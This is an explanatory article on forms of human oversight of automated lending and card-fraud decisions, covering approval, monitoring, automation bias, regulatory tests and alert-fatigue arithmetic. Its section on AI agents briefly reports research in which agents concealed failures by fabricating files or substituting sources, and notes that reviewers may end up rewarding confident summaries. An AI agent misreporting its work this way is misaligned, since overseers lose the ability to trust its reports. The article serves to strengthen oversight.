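# Human-in-command, human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop: choosing human oversight for automated financial decisions

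## Automated decisions and the three forms of human oversight

Human oversight is the role people keep in decisions that a machine makes or prepares. Banks, insurers and fund managers use software to block payments, grant loans, pick investments and move money, and for each use someone must decide who, if anyone, reviews the result before it takes effect. Policy documents name three forms of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision, usually by approving or rejecting what the system proposes. With a human on the loop, the system acts alone within limits while a person monitors it and can step in or stop it. With a human in command, people have authority over all of the system's activity, including whether to use it at all. A firm can combine these forms. For example, a bank's board may approve the use of a lending model, an analyst may monitor its approval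 rate daily, and a credit officer may still sign off the largest loans.

Automated decision-making is the use of a system, with or without AI, to make a decision or to produce the recommendation that settles it. Much of the automation in finance is old and contains no AI. For example, a line of code that rejects every applicant under 18 makes an automated decision each time it runs. Systems that make recommendations to a person are harder to classify. If a loan officer reads a credit score alongside payslips and a phone call, and then makes up their own mind, the score is decision support, meaning that it only informs the officer's decision. If the officer approves whatever the system proposes, the recommendation settles the matter and the decision is automated. A firm can tell which of these it has only from the officer's daily practice, not from the job description.

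### One decision, step by step

A decision cycle is one pass from input to output to action, such as one loan application or one trade. For a loan, the input is the application, which includes the applicant's income, debts and payment history. A model uses these to estimate the probability of default, *p*. The system compares *p* with a cut-off and outputs "approve", "decline" or "refer to a person". In the action step, the lender pays out the money or sends a refusal.

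People make much of this decision in advance. Suppose the lender earns £500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £3,000 on one that defaults. If the probability of default is *p*, the expected profit is 500(1 − *p*) − 3,000*p*, which is above zero only when *p* is below one in seven, or about 14%. Once a manager adopts that cut-off, it applies to every later application. Lowering it to 10% would change the outcome for many applicants the manager has never seen.

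So there are four places where a person can stand:

- Before the cycle, people design the system, set its limits and give or refuse permission to run it.
- Inside the cycle, a person stands between output and action, and the money does not move until that person agrees.
- Beside the cycle, the actions go ahead while a person watches the stream of them and can pause it.
- After the cycle, auditors examine past decisions, and a refused customer can appeal to someone with the power to reverse the refusal.

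Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, split these positions by timing. They use "control" for operational measures that aim to prevent failures before or during a system's operation. They use "oversight" for governance or after-the-fact work that detects failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid future ones. Most policy writing uses "human oversight" for both, as is usual in finance. But their distinction shows that an alarm can help prevent a failure only if somebody can then stop the system.

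Manheim and Homewood also explain when a person can safely be absent during the cycle. A fuel injector pump works too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers build in every limit beforehand. This works because they can specify all the situations in which those limits have to hold. Lending is different because applicants have circumstances that nobody foresaw, and the economy changes while the model is in use. Manheim and Homewood conclude that some continuing human attention is necessary where the limits are incomplete.

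Whether a person counts as in the loop can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector is in the loop if the system includes both the machines and the inspector, but oversees it from outside if the system includes only the machines. A bank's fraud team that phones customers about blocked payments could be described either way. When a firm reports that it has a human in the loop, it therefore helps to ask which steps the loop includes.

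### Where the words come from

The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where a system in a feedback loop repeatedly measures its output, compares it with a target and adjusts. Aviation researchers described a pilot as "out of the loop" when the autopilot had been flying for so long that the pilot no longer clearly understood what the aircraft was doing. In weapons policy, the phrase became the basis for a scale of human control.

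*Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and set out the familiar three-level scale of human involvement. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". A human-on-the-loop weapon can do so while an operator supervises and can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do so without human input. The report quoted a US Air Force forecast that humans would increasingly "no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'".

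Two days after that report came out, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched the directive's terms to its own, equating "human-supervised" with "on the loop". The Department of Defense allowed human-supervised weapons to choose and engage targets, other than people, in the local defence of crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". Such attacks arrive too fast, or in too great a number, for someone to approve each shot, and banks face much the same problem with card fraud.

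The military debate also showed that a label guarantees little about how much control a person has. Human Rights Watch classed a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervisor was nominally on the loop but had a role so limited that the weapon was in effect out of it. One of its examples, the C-RAM, came close. This gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, and it gave its operator about half a second to overrule it, according to the robotics writer Peter W. Singer. A label can also understate human control. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself and which its maker, Anduril, markets as having an "operator on the loop". Yet the operator makes the final call on every target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. The form of oversight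 is therefore a choice about how to run a machine and is not fixed by the machine's abilities. A lender can likewise use the same credit model to advise its staff or to approve loans directly.

The directive's current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The loop vocabulary had no term for this second kind of authority, which is over whether a system should exist and be used rather than over individual shots.

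European policy supplied one. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of the EU, had called for a "human-in-command" approach in 2017. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel advising the European Commission, put the term beside the two older ones in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). "Out of the loop" was not among the group's options. Its definitions run as follows:

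- Human-in-the-loop is "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system".
- Human-on-the-loop is "the capability for human intervention during the design cycle of the system", together with "monitoring the system's operation".
- Human-in-command is "the capability to oversee the overall activity of the AI system", its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects included, and the ability "to decide when and how to use the system in any particular situation".

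The group added to the first definition that intervention in every cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". It is impossible for some decisions because they are over before anyone could read them. Whether it is desirable is more open to dispute, because that depends on what the person would add and what harm the delay would do.

The definition of human-on-the-loop is odd because it places intervention in the design phase and leaves only monitoring while the system runs, whereas Human Rights Watch had given the operator the power to override. A monitor who can't stop anything is closer to an auditor, so the more useful meaning, which is also the common one, includes the power to intervene during operation. Human-in-command sits above the other two forms, since whoever holds that authority can also decide whether a person must approve each case or monitoring is enough. Some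 authors use "human-in-command" for plain decision support, which is different because an adviser who makes every decision with a system's help may have had no say in whether the firm bought the system.

The guidelines list human oversight as one of seven requirements, and it is worth keeping apart from three of its neighbours. Transparency lets people see what a system did and why, but by itself gives nobody the power to change the result. Testing measures how well a system performs on the cases its testers thought of, while oversight has to deal with the others as they arise. Legal liability determines who pays for harm, and a firm can bear it in full without anyone having watched the system for a minute. (Manheim and Homewood do count liability as a remedial kind of oversight.)

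### Four decisions in finance

Firms usually rate a system's risk before they choose a form of oversight, but the rating means little unless it applies to a particular decision. The four decisions below differ widely in speed, size and how long a mistake stays hidden.

**Blocking a suspicious card payment.** When a customer taps a card, the shop sends a payment request to the bank that issued the card. The bank's system scores the payment for signs of fraud, using the amount, the merchant, the place and the cardholder's habits. It then approves the payment, declines it or asks the customer to confirm it on a phone. The scoring takes a fraction of a second, and a large bank scores millions of payments a day. If the system wrongly blocks a payment, an honest customer can't use the card at the till and will often complain at once. A fraudulent payment that the system approves is discovered when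 the cardholder notices it.

**Approving a consumer loan.** As in the worked example above, the system estimates the probability of default, applies the cut-off, and approves, declines or refers the application. It may answer within seconds, though the transaction doesn't require that speed. The lender discovers bad approvals over months or years as borrowers miss payments, but it rarely discovers bad refusals because it never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

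When an app recommends a fund to a saver, it first asks about income, goals and how large a loss they could bear. It then places the saver in a risk band, filters the available funds and shows one at the top of the screen with a short explanation. The saver formally makes the decision by pressing a button, but the recommendation often determines it because many savers have no other evidence to weigh against it. The firm chose the available funds beforehand and knows what it earns on each.

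A pension scheme can use an automated system to help decide how much to commit to an unlisted infrastructure fund. The fund will buy or build assets such as toll roads and power lines, hold them, and return the money over about 15 years. Because the fund is unlisted, its shares do not trade on an exchange, and a scheme that wants to leave early has to find a private buyer, perhaps at a steep discount. The system reads the fund's documents, projects its cash flows under different assumptions about inflation and interest rates, compares them with the pensions the scheme will owe, and proposes a sum to commit. Each decision takes weeks or months, and a scheme may make only a handful in a decade. It learns the full result of each one long after the people involved have moved on.

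### How much firms delegate now

The best current figures on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, come from the UK. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the conduct regulator, included detailed questions about them. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy, which can initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the remaining answers. Decision support was the most common use, at 80% of firms, while 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. These figures overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent. Including plans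 for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

The 2% is a share of firms and concerns agents, so it doesn't show that people still make nearly all the decisions. A conventional fraud model that declines a card payment with nobody watching probably falls outside the survey question. The regulators' 2024 survey counted uses of AI instead of firms, and 55% of those uses involved some degree of automated decision-making, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, although only 2% were fully autonomous. Because the two surveys counted different things, the matching 2% figures don't show a trend. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, published in July 2026, does describe one, with firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems "empowered and trained to take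 them".

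## Human-in-the-loop: a person approves each decision

Having a person approve every decision suits lending better than card payments, because a loan applicant can wait an hour for an answer but a shopper at a till can't. The protection this gives depends on what the reviewer does with each file before deciding.

### One loan approval

The lender from the earlier example makes £500 on a repaid loan, loses £3,000 on a default and refuses applicants whose chance of default is above about 14%. The model estimates a new applicant's chance of default at 17% and recommends a refusal. Because the lender keeps a person in the loop, the file goes to a credit officer before the applicant hears anything.

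The officer's screen shows the applicant's income, debts and payment history, the proposed refusal, the 17%, and the two factors that raised it most: a high card balance and two missed payments in the past year. The officer can compare the stated income with payslips, check bank statements to see whether the payments were really missed, and phone the applicant, who may explain why. The officer can't check the 17% this way. One borrower either defaults or doesn't, so no single case can prove the figure wrong, and the screen doesn't show whether the model gives missed payments too much weight.

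Suppose the applicant explains on the phone that both payments failed because a bank cancelled a direct debit by mistake, and sends the bank's letter of apology, which the model did not have. If the officer then puts the risk nearer 8%, the expected result changes from a loss of £95 to a profit of £220, and approval makes sense.

The officer can accept the model's refusal with one click, but overriding it may require choosing a reason from a list, writing an explanation, attaching the letter and, for a larger loan, finding a colleague to countersign. Overriding also exposes the officer to more blame. If the borrower defaults, the file shows the officer's name next to the model's warning, whereas nobody learns that a mistakenly refused applicant would have repaid.

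A useful record contains the model's version and inputs, its proposal, the documents the officer opened, the times of opening and deciding, the final decision and the reasons for it. If the lender keeps only the final decision, it can't count how often officers overrode the model. Without the times, it can't tell whether an officer reviewed the proposal or just clicked through.

### What a real review requires

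The example suggests five conditions:

- The reviewer has information that the system lacks, or can get it.
- There is enough time to read the file and follow up a doubt.
- The reviewer knows enough about lending, and about this model's weaknesses, to recognise a bad proposal.
- The reviewer has the authority to change the outcome.
- Disagreeing with the system carries no penalty, whether in pay, workload or blame.

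The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a similar list in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It adds that reviewers must want to reduce harm to the people affected. The paper mainly discusses twelve assumptions about oversight that the EDPS considers mistaken.

Two of the assumptions are that a system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. But a credit model with no referral rule will score a very odd application just as it scores any other. Organisations also make three assumptions about the reviewers: that they know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

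The other seven assumptions are about how people and machines work together. Organisations assume that a system's suggestion leaves human judgement unaffected, that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it, that the supervisor has the authority to disagree, and that the override controls work. They also assume that a person and a machine together outperform either alone, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight makes up for a poor system.

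A system's suggestion can sway the person reviewing it through automation bias, the tendency to accept an output because a system produced it. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings suggested by AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggested rating was wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too. Explanations don't reliably help. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, accuracy dropped when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation. A credit officer who reads "two missed payments" beside a recommended refusal could likewise accept it when it is wrong, because the reason is true and sounds sufficient.

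A reviewer may have authority over automated decisions only on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy caseloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The way the system presented its results also made it hard to judge whether they were accurate or suited the jobseeker. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayment of supposed welfare overpayments, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management set volume targets and many employees processed notices without a proper review. Pressure from managers played a part in both failures, and a bank could create similar pressure with an ordinary productivity bonus.

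### How much time each case gets

A lender can calculate how long reviewers will have for each case before it hires them. If it receives 2,000 applications a day and a proper review takes 10 minutes, it needs about 333 reviewer-hours a day. Ten reviewers working eight hours each supply 80 hours, an average of 2.4 minutes per application. In general, if *R* reviewers each work *H* hours and share *N* cases, they have an average of 60*RH*/*N* minutes per case.

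In practice, officers have less than 2.4 minutes per application, because that figure leaves no time for breaks, meetings or phone calls. If 100 difficult applications take 20 minutes each, the remaining 1,900 get about 88 seconds each. An override that takes 15 minutes uses up the time for six other cases. A daily quota therefore penalizes officers for each override, even if no manager intended it to, because they have to rush through other files to make up the time.

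The lender could employ 42 reviewers instead of ten, or it could give a full ten minutes to 480 applications and let the system decide the other 1,520 with nobody in the loop. The EDPS accepts that reviewing a sample may be the only practical choice at high volumes, but points out that sampling finds errors after the decisions have taken effect and may miss errors affecting people outside the sample. If the lender keeps ten reviewers and sends them all 2,000 files, it can't honestly claim that every application was reviewed.

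### Three setups and how they fail

Time is only one part of the design. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort arrangements by how far a person's answers can change the result. They use an idea from the theory of computation, the oracle machine, which is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the reply. Here the outside source is a person. They call a question a "real query" if different answers can lead to different outputs, not counting a halt with no output as one of those outputs.

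In **trivial monitoring**, there are no real queries, so the person can only let the program finish or stop it. For example, an officer may be able to hold back a payout but not change the amount or the verdict. Chiodo and colleagues treat this setup as a form of human-on-the-loop, but under the European Commission's definition, the same officer is in the loop if they must release every payout.

With **endpoint action**, the program makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output. The officer in the example above has this role if they can choose to approve the loan, refuse it or offer a smaller one.

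**Involved interaction** means that the program makes more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance, and each answer can change what it does next. In the credit example, the system might ask whether an applicant's postcode is relevant, or what information should stand in for a missing credit history. A fixed questionnaire doesn't qualify, because twenty yes-or-no questions set in advance are mathematically equivalent to one choice among 2²⁰ (about a million) options, although no person could work through a menu that long.

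Chiodo and colleagues group failures by whether they arise from the AI, the workflow, the interface, the person or outside pressures. Each oversight setup has its own weak points. A monitor with little to do is prone to fatigue and automation bias, and may lack the courage to stop a process that everyone else expects to continue. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian after driving itself for 19 minutes. It first warned its human operator 0.2 seconds before impact.

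When a person acts only at the end of a process, the risk is concentrated in that moment, so a poor display or a late alert can ruin the decision. When fire broke out at Notre-Dame in 2019, the alarm system sent the monitoring office a message that didn't give the exact location. The employee on duty, who was on his third day in the job, had to send a guard to look. The guard climbed to the wrong attic, and more than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade. A credit officer who receives only a risk score similarly has a warning but doesn't know where to look.

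Involved interaction gives the person more chances to catch an error early, but it also blurs roles. Small biases can accumulate over many exchanges, and a long dialogue may make it seem that the person has influence when they have little. Responsibility is also harder to assign, because each of the person's answers changes the program's next step, which in turn affects the person's next answer. Chiodo and colleagues accept this drawback and want the law to require at least endpoint action in high-stakes decisions, and ideally involved interaction.

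Their argument is based on what each setup makes possible, and they did not measure whether reviewers in long exchanges catch more bad loans. The extra exchanges also take time that a lender with 2.4 minutes per case doesn't have. The minimum is easier to defend, because an officer who can only say "stop" cannot act on the bank's letter of apology.

### When approval is only nominal

An approval is nominal if the reviewer would not have changed the outcome whatever the file contained. How often reviewers agree with the system is not enough to show this. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers could have stopped thinking, or the recommendations could usually have been right.

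Better evidence comes from how reviewers behave. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, whether harder cases take longer, and whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. The most direct check is to plant known errors. If a lender adds 40 files with an obviously false income to the queue and reviewers pass 30 of them, it learns more than it would from a year of agreement rates. The paper warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that measures of this kind lose their value once they become targets. For example, officers who know that the lender times them can leave a file open without reviewing it.

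The law makes a similar distinction. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Under European regulators' guidelines, a "token review" does not take a decision outside Article 22. A lender whose officers merely click through decisions can therefore still comply with the law, but only if it meets the rules for automated decisions.

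The EU's Court of Justice extended this reasoning to credit bureaus in December 2023, in a case about the German bureau SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Chiodo and colleagues classify the setup as trivial monitoring because the person who appeared to make the lender's final choice considered only the score, which a machine could have done. In February 2025 the court added, in case C-203/22, that firms must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must make that claim to an authority or court and can't simply refuse to answer. This duty to explain gives lenders another reason to keep the detailed record described above.

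Regulators also enforce the article outside finance. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without adequate human review or proper information, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The authority's deputy chair said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". Uber said it would appeal.

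Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, and the existing article applies in the meantime.

The UK has already replaced its version with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The UK now permits significant automated decisions with safeguards, but keeps tighter restrictions on those that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards"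 (quoted by Inside Privacy).

The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out the test for meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision early enough to affect the outcome, be able to influence it, have the discretion to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. This applies to every decision, so spot checks don't count, and neither does having designed the system. The review has to come before the decision takes effect. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank has no meaningful human involvement because its system raises credit limits automatically and a person looks at a case only if the customer complains.

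The ICO also excludes simple rules that people set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, because the system makes no judgement of its own. By that reasoning, the line of code that rejects applicants under 18 probably falls outside the UK rules, although it makes automated decisions in the ordinary sense. The guidance is not final. In its report *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026), the ICO still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

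The UK test covers most of the five conditions set out earlier. It does not specify a review time in minutes, and although reviewers should consider the relevant data, they are not required to have any information that the system lacks.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on lending and hiring to test whether reviewers can correct a discriminatory system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment in full.

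The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public, 274 in Italy and 254 in Germany, to act as applicants. For the hiring scenario, each person added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. For the lending scenario, each person received a loan of 100 experimental currency units, worth €4.30. The loan grew to 300 units, and the person then chose how much to return. On average, they returned 108.

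The team used these results to train models to predict who would be among the top 30%. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. In lending, the generic model was 91.7% accurate and the fair one 84.5%, but both figures may be too high because the team had too little data for a separate test set.

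The reviewers were 1,411 professionals, 705 from banking and 706 from human resources, split almost evenly between the two countries. 460 decided without AI, 474 saw advice from a fair model and 477 saw advice from a generic one. Each reviewer picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers told them whether the AI took gender and nationality into account, and showed them how it graded every characteristic. Reviewers' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they had chosen had actually performed.

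Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time, but those with AI earned no more than those without it. The professionals were also no more likely to follow the fair models than the discriminatory ones.

Yet the advice still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women and Germans. Advice from a fair model removed the bias against men but not the nationality bias. Advice from a generic model led to a bias against women instead, and Italian applicants lost out as well. The reviewers' own stated preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups.

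So the reviewers ignored much of the good advice and accepted some of the bad. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a system's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy design unit, concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". The data support that conclusion for this setup, but they don't show that review makes every system worse. Whether review lowers a lender's expected losses is a separate question.

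The team deliberately gave the models and the professionals the same few characteristics to work from. The professionals couldn't ring anyone or open a bank statement, so the experiment tested reviewers who lacked the first condition for a real review. Many officers who see only a score and a summary are in the same position. The task was a simple game with a few euros at stake, which is very different from deciding on a mortgage. The models were small statistical classifiers that showed plus and minus signs, and a current language model that writes a fluent paragraph for each applicant might well persuade people more often.

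In interviews with 13 of the participants, the professionals said they judged individual circumstances and soft qualities better than a machine. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. But the interviewees also put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the machine and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right, both of which a lender can provide at little cost.

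### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

Most approval screens show the proposal first. This is quick and can alert an officer to a problem they would have missed. It also makes anchoring more likely, in which a person's judgement stays close to the first answer they see. The radiologists' errors show that a wrong suggestion can strongly influence even specialists.

Alternatively, the officer reads the documents, records a provisional decision and only then sees the model's output. If the two agree, the case is finished. If they differ, the officer decides again and explains the choice, or a second officer reviews the file. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of "pre-commitment" because it prevents anchoring and leaves evidence for later analysis. The EDPS suggests it for tasks that aren't urgent, and most consumer lending isn't.

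When officers record their own view before seeing the model's recommendation, the lender can see how often they change their minds. Suppose an officer's first view differs from the recommendation in 100 cases, and the officer switches to the recommendation in 90. If the officer had seen the recommendation first, as is usual, those 90 would look like ordinary agreement. Instead, the lender can examine them, find out which of the approved loans defaulted, and look for signs of whether the officer was learning from the model or deferring to it.

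Judging first has two drawbacks. It takes the full ten minutes, because the officer can't use the proposal as a shortcut. A lender short of staff might therefore keep it for applicants near the cut-off, say between 10% and 18%. It also doesn't correct the officer's own prejudices. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals who worked without AI favoured applicants from their preferred groups, and an officer who commits to a view before seeing a fair model's advice may defend that view afterwards. The experiment can't show which order is better, because everyone with AI support saw the AI's grades before choosing. If the lender has tested the model carefully for bias, showing its answer first may do less harm in routine cases. The case for judging first is stronger where the officer can find out information that the model lacks.

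### When AI agents ask for the approvals

All of this assumes one proposal per application, but an AI agent may ask permission at several steps. Some UK financial firms already use agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. An agent handling a loan might ask before it requests bank statements, queries a credit bureau, contacts the applicant's employer, sets the terms, writes the offer and sends it. The lender's 2,000 applications would then produce 12,000 requests, and its ten reviewers would have 24 seconds for each.

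Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents already produce plans, intermediate results and explanations faster than users can properly review them. Users develop "approval fatigue" and keep approving without paying close attention. Much of the evidence comes from software developers supervising coding agents, and nobody has yet shown how large the effect is among credit officers. Credit officers work under similar conditions, though, with frequent requests, rare errors and pressure to keep work moving.

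Agents also weaken the reviewer's independence. In the earlier example, the officer could compare the model's proposal with payslips and bank statements. If an agent collects those documents and writes the summary, the officer has to check the system using evidence it supplied. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach. The officer therefore needs access to the original documents, and somebody should compare the agent's account of its work with the raw log of its actions.

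Reviewers may get worse at their work over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less able they are to take over when it fails. Officers who only approve loans gradually lose the skill of assessing them. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use approvals to train agents further, in which case tired reviewers would reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim.

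Mitchell and colleagues propose regular work without AI, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and reviewers who gain nothing from approving a decision. Each measure has some support in research on automation, but they have not tested the combination on working agents. They also suggest reducing the number of approval requests. Software can check facts that need no judgement, such as whether a payslip matches the stated income, and the agent can finish a unit of work before presenting it for review.

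Grouping the six requests into one file brings the total back to 2,000 a day and the time per file to 2.4 minutes. To reach ten minutes per file, the lender still has to hire 32 more officers or let the agent complete about three-quarters of the applications without human approval.

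## Human-on-the-loop: a person monitors and can intervene

A lender that lets a system complete most applications on its own can still have someone watch the results and step in. Card payments need this form of oversight because they are too quick for anyone to approve one by one. Any harm keeps growing until the person monitoring notices and stops it.

### From the first limit to the safe state

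Before a bank switches on a fraud system, it sets limits that hold whatever the model recommends. It might let the system block payments but not close accounts, and switch it automatically to simpler rules if it blocks more than 5% of payments in ten minutes. (Who sets such limits is a question for human-in-command.)

Next, the bank chooses the signals to watch. Nobody can read a million payments a day, so the person monitoring sees summary figures, such as the share of payments blocked in each country and the number of customers calling to complain. The share of blocked payments updates within seconds, but the bank may not learn about missed fraud until days later, when cardholders check their statements. The bank also sets an alert threshold for each signal. If the system normally blocks about 1% of payments, an alert might sound at 2%.

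In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues describe the person's part as a loop of four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and other fields. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not on finance, and they didn't measure whether it reduces harm. It is still useful for finding the weak point in a monitoring job.

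Monitoring succeeds only if the person has the right information, notices it and interprets it correctly. Suppose the share of blocked payments jumps to 4% one evening. The system may be working well and blocking a wave of fraud, or a faulty data feed may be labelling domestic payments as foreign. To tell which, the person has to look at some of the blocked payments, so the screen needs to show these as well as the total.

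Assessing the risk means estimating how many customers the problem affects, how badly, and whether it is spreading. The monitor then decides whether to act, ideally using guidelines written on a calmer day. To intervene, they need the authority, the skill and the willingness to act, and the action itself must be practical at that moment. They have three main options:

- **Pause** the system or part of it, for example by switching off the rule about foreign payments.
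- **Reverse** what it has done, by unblocking cards and telling customers to try again.
- **Hand over** to someone else, such as the developers who can repair the data feed.

Gaube and colleagues place those developers in a separate "systemic" layer of oversight, where people watch for trends over days or weeks and can retrain or redesign the system. In a third layer, compliance, people enforce legal and contractual duties. The person on duty at six o'clock needs a way to contact people in both layers.

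The bank also has to plan how to handle payments while the model is paused. At a million payments a day, declining everything would turn away nearly 700 payments a minute, while approving everything would let all the fraud through. A safer fallback might approve small payments at familiar merchants and ask cardholders to confirm the rest on their phones. The bank should test that fallback in advance, since a monitor who expects a pause to cause chaos will hesitate to order one.

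### What 10,890 alerts do to attention

Besides watching totals, a fraud team receives alerts about individual payments. Suppose 1,000 of the bank's million daily payments are fraudulent, and its model flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the honest ones. The team then receives 900 alerts about fraudulent payments and 9,990 about honest ones, so only about 8% of the 10,890 daily alerts are for fraud. The other 100 fraudulent payments go through with no alert.

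The model wrongly flags only 1% of honest payments, but there are 999 honest payments for every fraud. If *b* is the share of all payments that are fraudulent, *t* the share of frauds flagged and *f* the share of honest payments flagged, then the share of alerts that are fraud is *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is this small, reducing *f* raises that share far more than increasing *t* does. Catching every fraud would raise it only to 9%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 15%.

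If each alert takes three minutes to check, the bank needs 545 hours of work a day, or 68 analysts. With 20 analysts, each has about 545 alerts a day and 53 seconds per alert. About one in 12 alerts is fraud, so there is an 18% chance that any 20 alerts in a row will contain none. An analyst who clears every alert without looking is right 92% of the time. Because analysts learn that the system's warnings are usually wrong, they are tempted to dismiss them, which is the opposite of automation bias.

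The number of alerts is also a poor guide to the amount of fraud. If fraud doubled overnight to 0.2% of payments, alerts would rise only from 10,890 to 11,780, or about 8%. A monitor watching that total could easily attribute the increase to a busy shopping day.

The bank can help its analysts most by first asking cardholders to confirm flagged payments. Suppose 95% of honest customers do so on their phones, and no fraudster can. The analysts then have about 1,400 alerts, of which 900 (64%) are fraud, and nearly seven minutes for each. This doesn't work when the fraudster also has the phone or has talked the customer into making the payment, so the bank still needs some alerts that a customer's confirmation can't clear.

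### Where to set the threshold

The bank flags payments whose fraud score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also blocks more honest customers. The middle row of the table below repeats the example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures for the same model.

| Threshold | Frauds flagged | Honest payments flagged | Alerts a day | Alerts that are fraud | Frauds missed | Honest payments blocked |
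|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.2% | 2,698 | 26% | 300 | 1,998 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 10,890 | 8% | 100 | 9,990 |
| Low | 97% | 4% | 40,930 | 2% | 30 | 39,960 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 200 more frauds and blocks 7,992 more honest payments, about 40 for each extra fraud caught. Lowering it again, from middle to low, blocks about 428 more honest payments for each extra fraud caught.

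If a missed fraud costs the bank £200 and a wrongly blocked payment costs it £3, the first move is worthwhile because it costs £120 to save £200, but the second is not, because it costs £1,284 to save the same amount. If a wrongly blocked payment costs £10, because some annoyed customers start using another bank's card, even the first move loses money and the high threshold is best. The bank can find its fraud losses in its accounts, but it has to estimate the cost of annoying customers. If it leaves that cost out, it will set the threshold too low and give its analysts too many alerts.

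### Loss before a stop

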